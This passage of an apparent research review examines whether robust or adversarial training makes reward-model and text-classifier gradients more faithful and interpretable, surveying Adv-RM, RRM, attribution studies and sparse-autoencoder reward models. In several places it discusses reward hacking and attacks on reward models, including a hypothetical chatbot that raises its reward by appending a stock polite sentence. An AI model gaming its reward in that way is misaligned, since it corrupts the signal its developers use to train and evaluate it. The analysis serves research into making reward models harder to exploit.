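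The paper compared Adv-RM with three remedies that need less compute. Adv-RM gave steadier training than two of them: averaging the scores of several reward models, and subtracting a multiple of the models' disagreement from that average. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that such ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it. Subtracting disagreement may also add noise when the responses are ordinary.

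The third remedy, RRM, adds comparisons between a response to the prompt and a response to some other prompt. This trains the reward model to prefer answers that fit the question. RRM was competitive with Adv-RM and needs no attacking model, but Adv-RM was more stable. The two can also be combined.

### Attributions in robust text classifiers

None of these experiments examined the reward model's gradient. The nearest evidence comes from text classifiers, where researchers use gradients to estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction. The simplest such attribution multiplies a token's embedding by its gradient. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along a straight line from an uninformative baseline e⁰ to the actual embedding e:

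attribution = (e − e⁰) · (average gradient along the line).

The attributions of all tokens add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the two ends of the path. When both ends are real tokens, averaging gradients along the path removes much of the arbitrariness of a single gradient, because the scores at the two ends determine the average slope between them. However, a common baseline, or starting point, is a vector of zeros, which is not a real token.

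Researchers call an attribution faithful if it reflects what the model actually used. They usually test this by removing the words with the highest attributions and measuring how the prediction changes. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, trained classifiers on reviews in which an attack had replaced words with synonyms. They then removed up to ten important words from each test review and averaged the loss of confidence:

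| Classifier and training | IMDB reviews | Movie Reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard | 7.78 | 33.43 | 12.78 |
| BERT, adversarial | 10.74 | 34.25 | 13.18 |
| RoBERTa, standard | 0.35 | 0.01 | −1.09 |
| RoBERTa, adversarial | 0.43 | 0.45 | −1.01 |

Every score rose, but most rose only slightly. The attributions came from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered texts, so the experiment is not direct evidence about gradients. The measure is also unstable. A BERT classifier trained with reviews translated into German and back scored 0.39 on Movie Reviews, while the other four BERT classifiers scored between 32 and 34, though it was just as accurate.

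*Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) is a larger test with integrated gradients. They trained 32 classifiers, one for each combination of two base models, four datasets and four attacks. For each text, they masked words one by one, starting with the most important, until the prediction changed. The fidelity score is 100 minus the average percentage of words they had to mask. They found no consistent effect of adversarial training on this score.

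The effect of adversarial training on scores for unaltered texts varied by dataset. On film reviews and tweets about climate change, every adversarially trained classifier scored within four points of its standard counterpart. On two collections of online comments, where the task was to detect toxic comments, all 16 classifiers gained between 11 and 82 points.

Those large gains are probably not improvements. About 91% of the comments in one of the two collections were harmless, and masking words in a harmless comment does not make it toxic. A classifier that changes its answer anyway gets a high fidelity score for making a mistake. Crothers and colleagues point out that masking important words closely resembles an adversarial attack, so the test can penalize a classifier for being robust.

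Masked text is also unlike anything in the training data. In one positive review, masking the three most important words lowered the classifier's confidence from 99% to 72%. Masking the next two left only one original word, but confidence rose to 95%.

Li, He and colleagues (2023) got a better result in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*. They penalized the length of the loss gradient and trained the classifier to keep its output stable when they perturbed the embeddings. On the SST film reviews, they measured how much the prediction depended on the words with the highest gradient-times-input attributions. With this training, that score rose from 0.26 to 0.43, while the score for randomly chosen words rose only from 0.19 to 0.22.

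However, Li and colleagues also trained the classifier's attention, which controls how it combines information from different words, to agree with its integrated gradients. That step is meant to improve faithfulness directly and may account for much of the gain, so we can't attribute all of it to robustness.

An attack can also change which words a classifier relies on without changing its prediction. In an example from *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (Chen and Ji, 2022), a model correctly classifies a film review as positive because of the word "clever". After an attack replaces that word with a synonym, the model still predicts positive, but because of the word "cinema". Ordinary adversarial training doesn't penalize this change because its loss depends only on the predictions. Chen and Ji therefore added a penalty for giving a word and its substitute different importance,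 and report more consistent attributions and more robust predictions.

*Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) compared base models and also found that robust predictions don't guarantee stable attributions. RoBERTa's predictions were much more robust than those of DistilBERT, a smaller model, but small changes of wording could disturb the attributions of both. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) shows that a malicious developer can also manipulate the gradients themselves.

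The evidence on whether robust training makes text attributions more faithful is mixed. Even a perfectly faithful attribution would describe only the model, not the quality of the text.

### Tracing a reward inside the model

Reward models are in one respect easier to analyse than chatbots, because their output is a single number. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for this purpose, uses the fact that the last step is linear:

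R = w · h + b,

where h is the network's final representation of the response and w is a fixed vector. Since h is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the layers, multiplying each output by w splits the score into contributions that add up exactly, with the final normalization step held fixed. These attributions are to layers, not words.

To test whether layers with large contributions also had large effects on the score when changed, Nadaf took one part of a layer's output from the rejected response, inserted it while the model processed the chosen one, and measured the change in score. The rank correlation between the two measures across the 64 parts averaged −0.26 for an 8B Skywork reward model and −0.03 for ArmoRM, another 8B reward model, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

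In the Skywork model, the final layer's main component contributed 5.6 points on a helpfulness comparison, but swapping it had almost no effect. Swapping the corresponding component of the first layer changed the score by 30 points. Nadaf explains that other paths can compensate for a change to a late layer but not to an early one.

That explanation cannot fully account for the final component, because only a normalization step comes after it. The cause may be how the experiment calculated one of the two quantities. For instance, the swap may not have reached the last token when the responses differed in length. The correlations also come from only one pair of responses for each of three qualities, so they are a reason to be cautious about attributions but don't measure how often attributions fail.

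In a second experiment, Nadaf looked for directions in the Skywork model's internal representation that correspond to six concepts, such as agreement and formality, and compared each with w. Adding more of a concept raised the score almost linearly, with a slope between 2.8 and 3.0 times the direction's cosine similarity with w for all six. A linear output layer would produce such a constant ratio automatically, so the match is weak evidence about how the model judges text. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, but both raised the score by similar amounts, so their directions may share a component unrelated to either.

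Another approach builds the explanation into the reward model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a language model. They discarded the later layers and made the reward a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features:

R = Σ wᵢzᵢ,

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i and wᵢ is its learned weight. Only a small share of the features can be active for any response. A feature for harmful advice, such as how to hide evidence of a crime, had a negative weight, and one for calculations and programming had a positive weight.

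Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe responses. Scores for the preferred responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while scores for all other responses hardly changed. Changing a feature's weight can affect only responses in which that feature is active, so the result mainly confirms that the feature is specific to safe responses. Their 4B model also scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for an 8B Skywork model, so restricting it to sparse features did not make it inaccurate.

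The design makes only the last step readable. An ordinary network still computes the features from the words, and the input gradient still passes through that network. A feature can also respond to text that doesn't fit its label. GPT-4o labelled one feature with a positive weight "ethical considerations", but it was active on the sentence "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A chatbot might raise its reward by adding such a sentence to every answer. Zhang and colleagues did not test the model under that kind of optimization.

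### Why the image result may not carry over

None of these studies measured whether robust training made a reward model's gradient more readable, or whether following the gradient improved the text more often. Tamber and colleagues' attack results suggest indirectly that combined training did not make the gradient a better guide to the model's own score. Gradient-guided search needed only about four fewer edits on average than random string edits, both before and after that training.

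The reason may be that the penalty assumes no altered response deserves a higher score than the original. This is nearly always true when the change adds typos or irrelevant sentences, as it is for tiny changes to an image, but swapping a token can correct an error.

Suppose a reward model scores both accuracy and an enthusiastic tone. Moving to token B in the earlier example raises the score by 1.25 points, 0.5 from accuracy and 0.75 from tone. The penalty is 1.56w, and it discourages both parts of the gain. If training reduced the penalty to zero, none of the swaps tried during training would raise the score, and the gradient would lose information about real improvements along with the flaws.

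Image gradients may also look clearer for a reason that has no close equivalent in text. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) traces the clean appearance of robust gradients to a penalty on the sum of their absolute values. If an attacker can change every pixel by at most ε, the largest first-order increase in the loss is

ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … ),

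where gᵢ is the slope for pixel i. The gradients (5, 0) and (3, 4) have the same length, but the sums are 5 and 7, so training favours the first, which is concentrated on one pixel. Over a whole image, this leaves a few strong areas that a person can recognize.

For text, a limit on how far each token's embedding can move would instead penalize the sum of the lengths of the tokens' gradients. This could concentrate the gradient on fewer words, making it clearer which ones matter. It would not show what to replace them with, because people cannot interpret the individual coordinates of an embedding.

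*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) instead argues that adversarial training keeps an image classifier's gradients closer to the image manifold. Token sequences are isolated points, so they have no direct counterpart to this manifold. The paper also found that classifiers with more interpretable gradients were less accurate.

A direct test would be straightforward, because Tamber and colleagues have released their models. For each response, a language model could propose a list of plausible word swaps. Researchers could then pick one swap using the standard reward model's gradient, one using the robust model's gradient, and one at random, and ask people whether each swap improved the text. The random swaps would show how much of any improvement comes from the language model's proposals. If people judged the robust model's swaps to be improvements more often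 than the standard model's, its gradient would be the better guide to writing, whether or not it looked readable.
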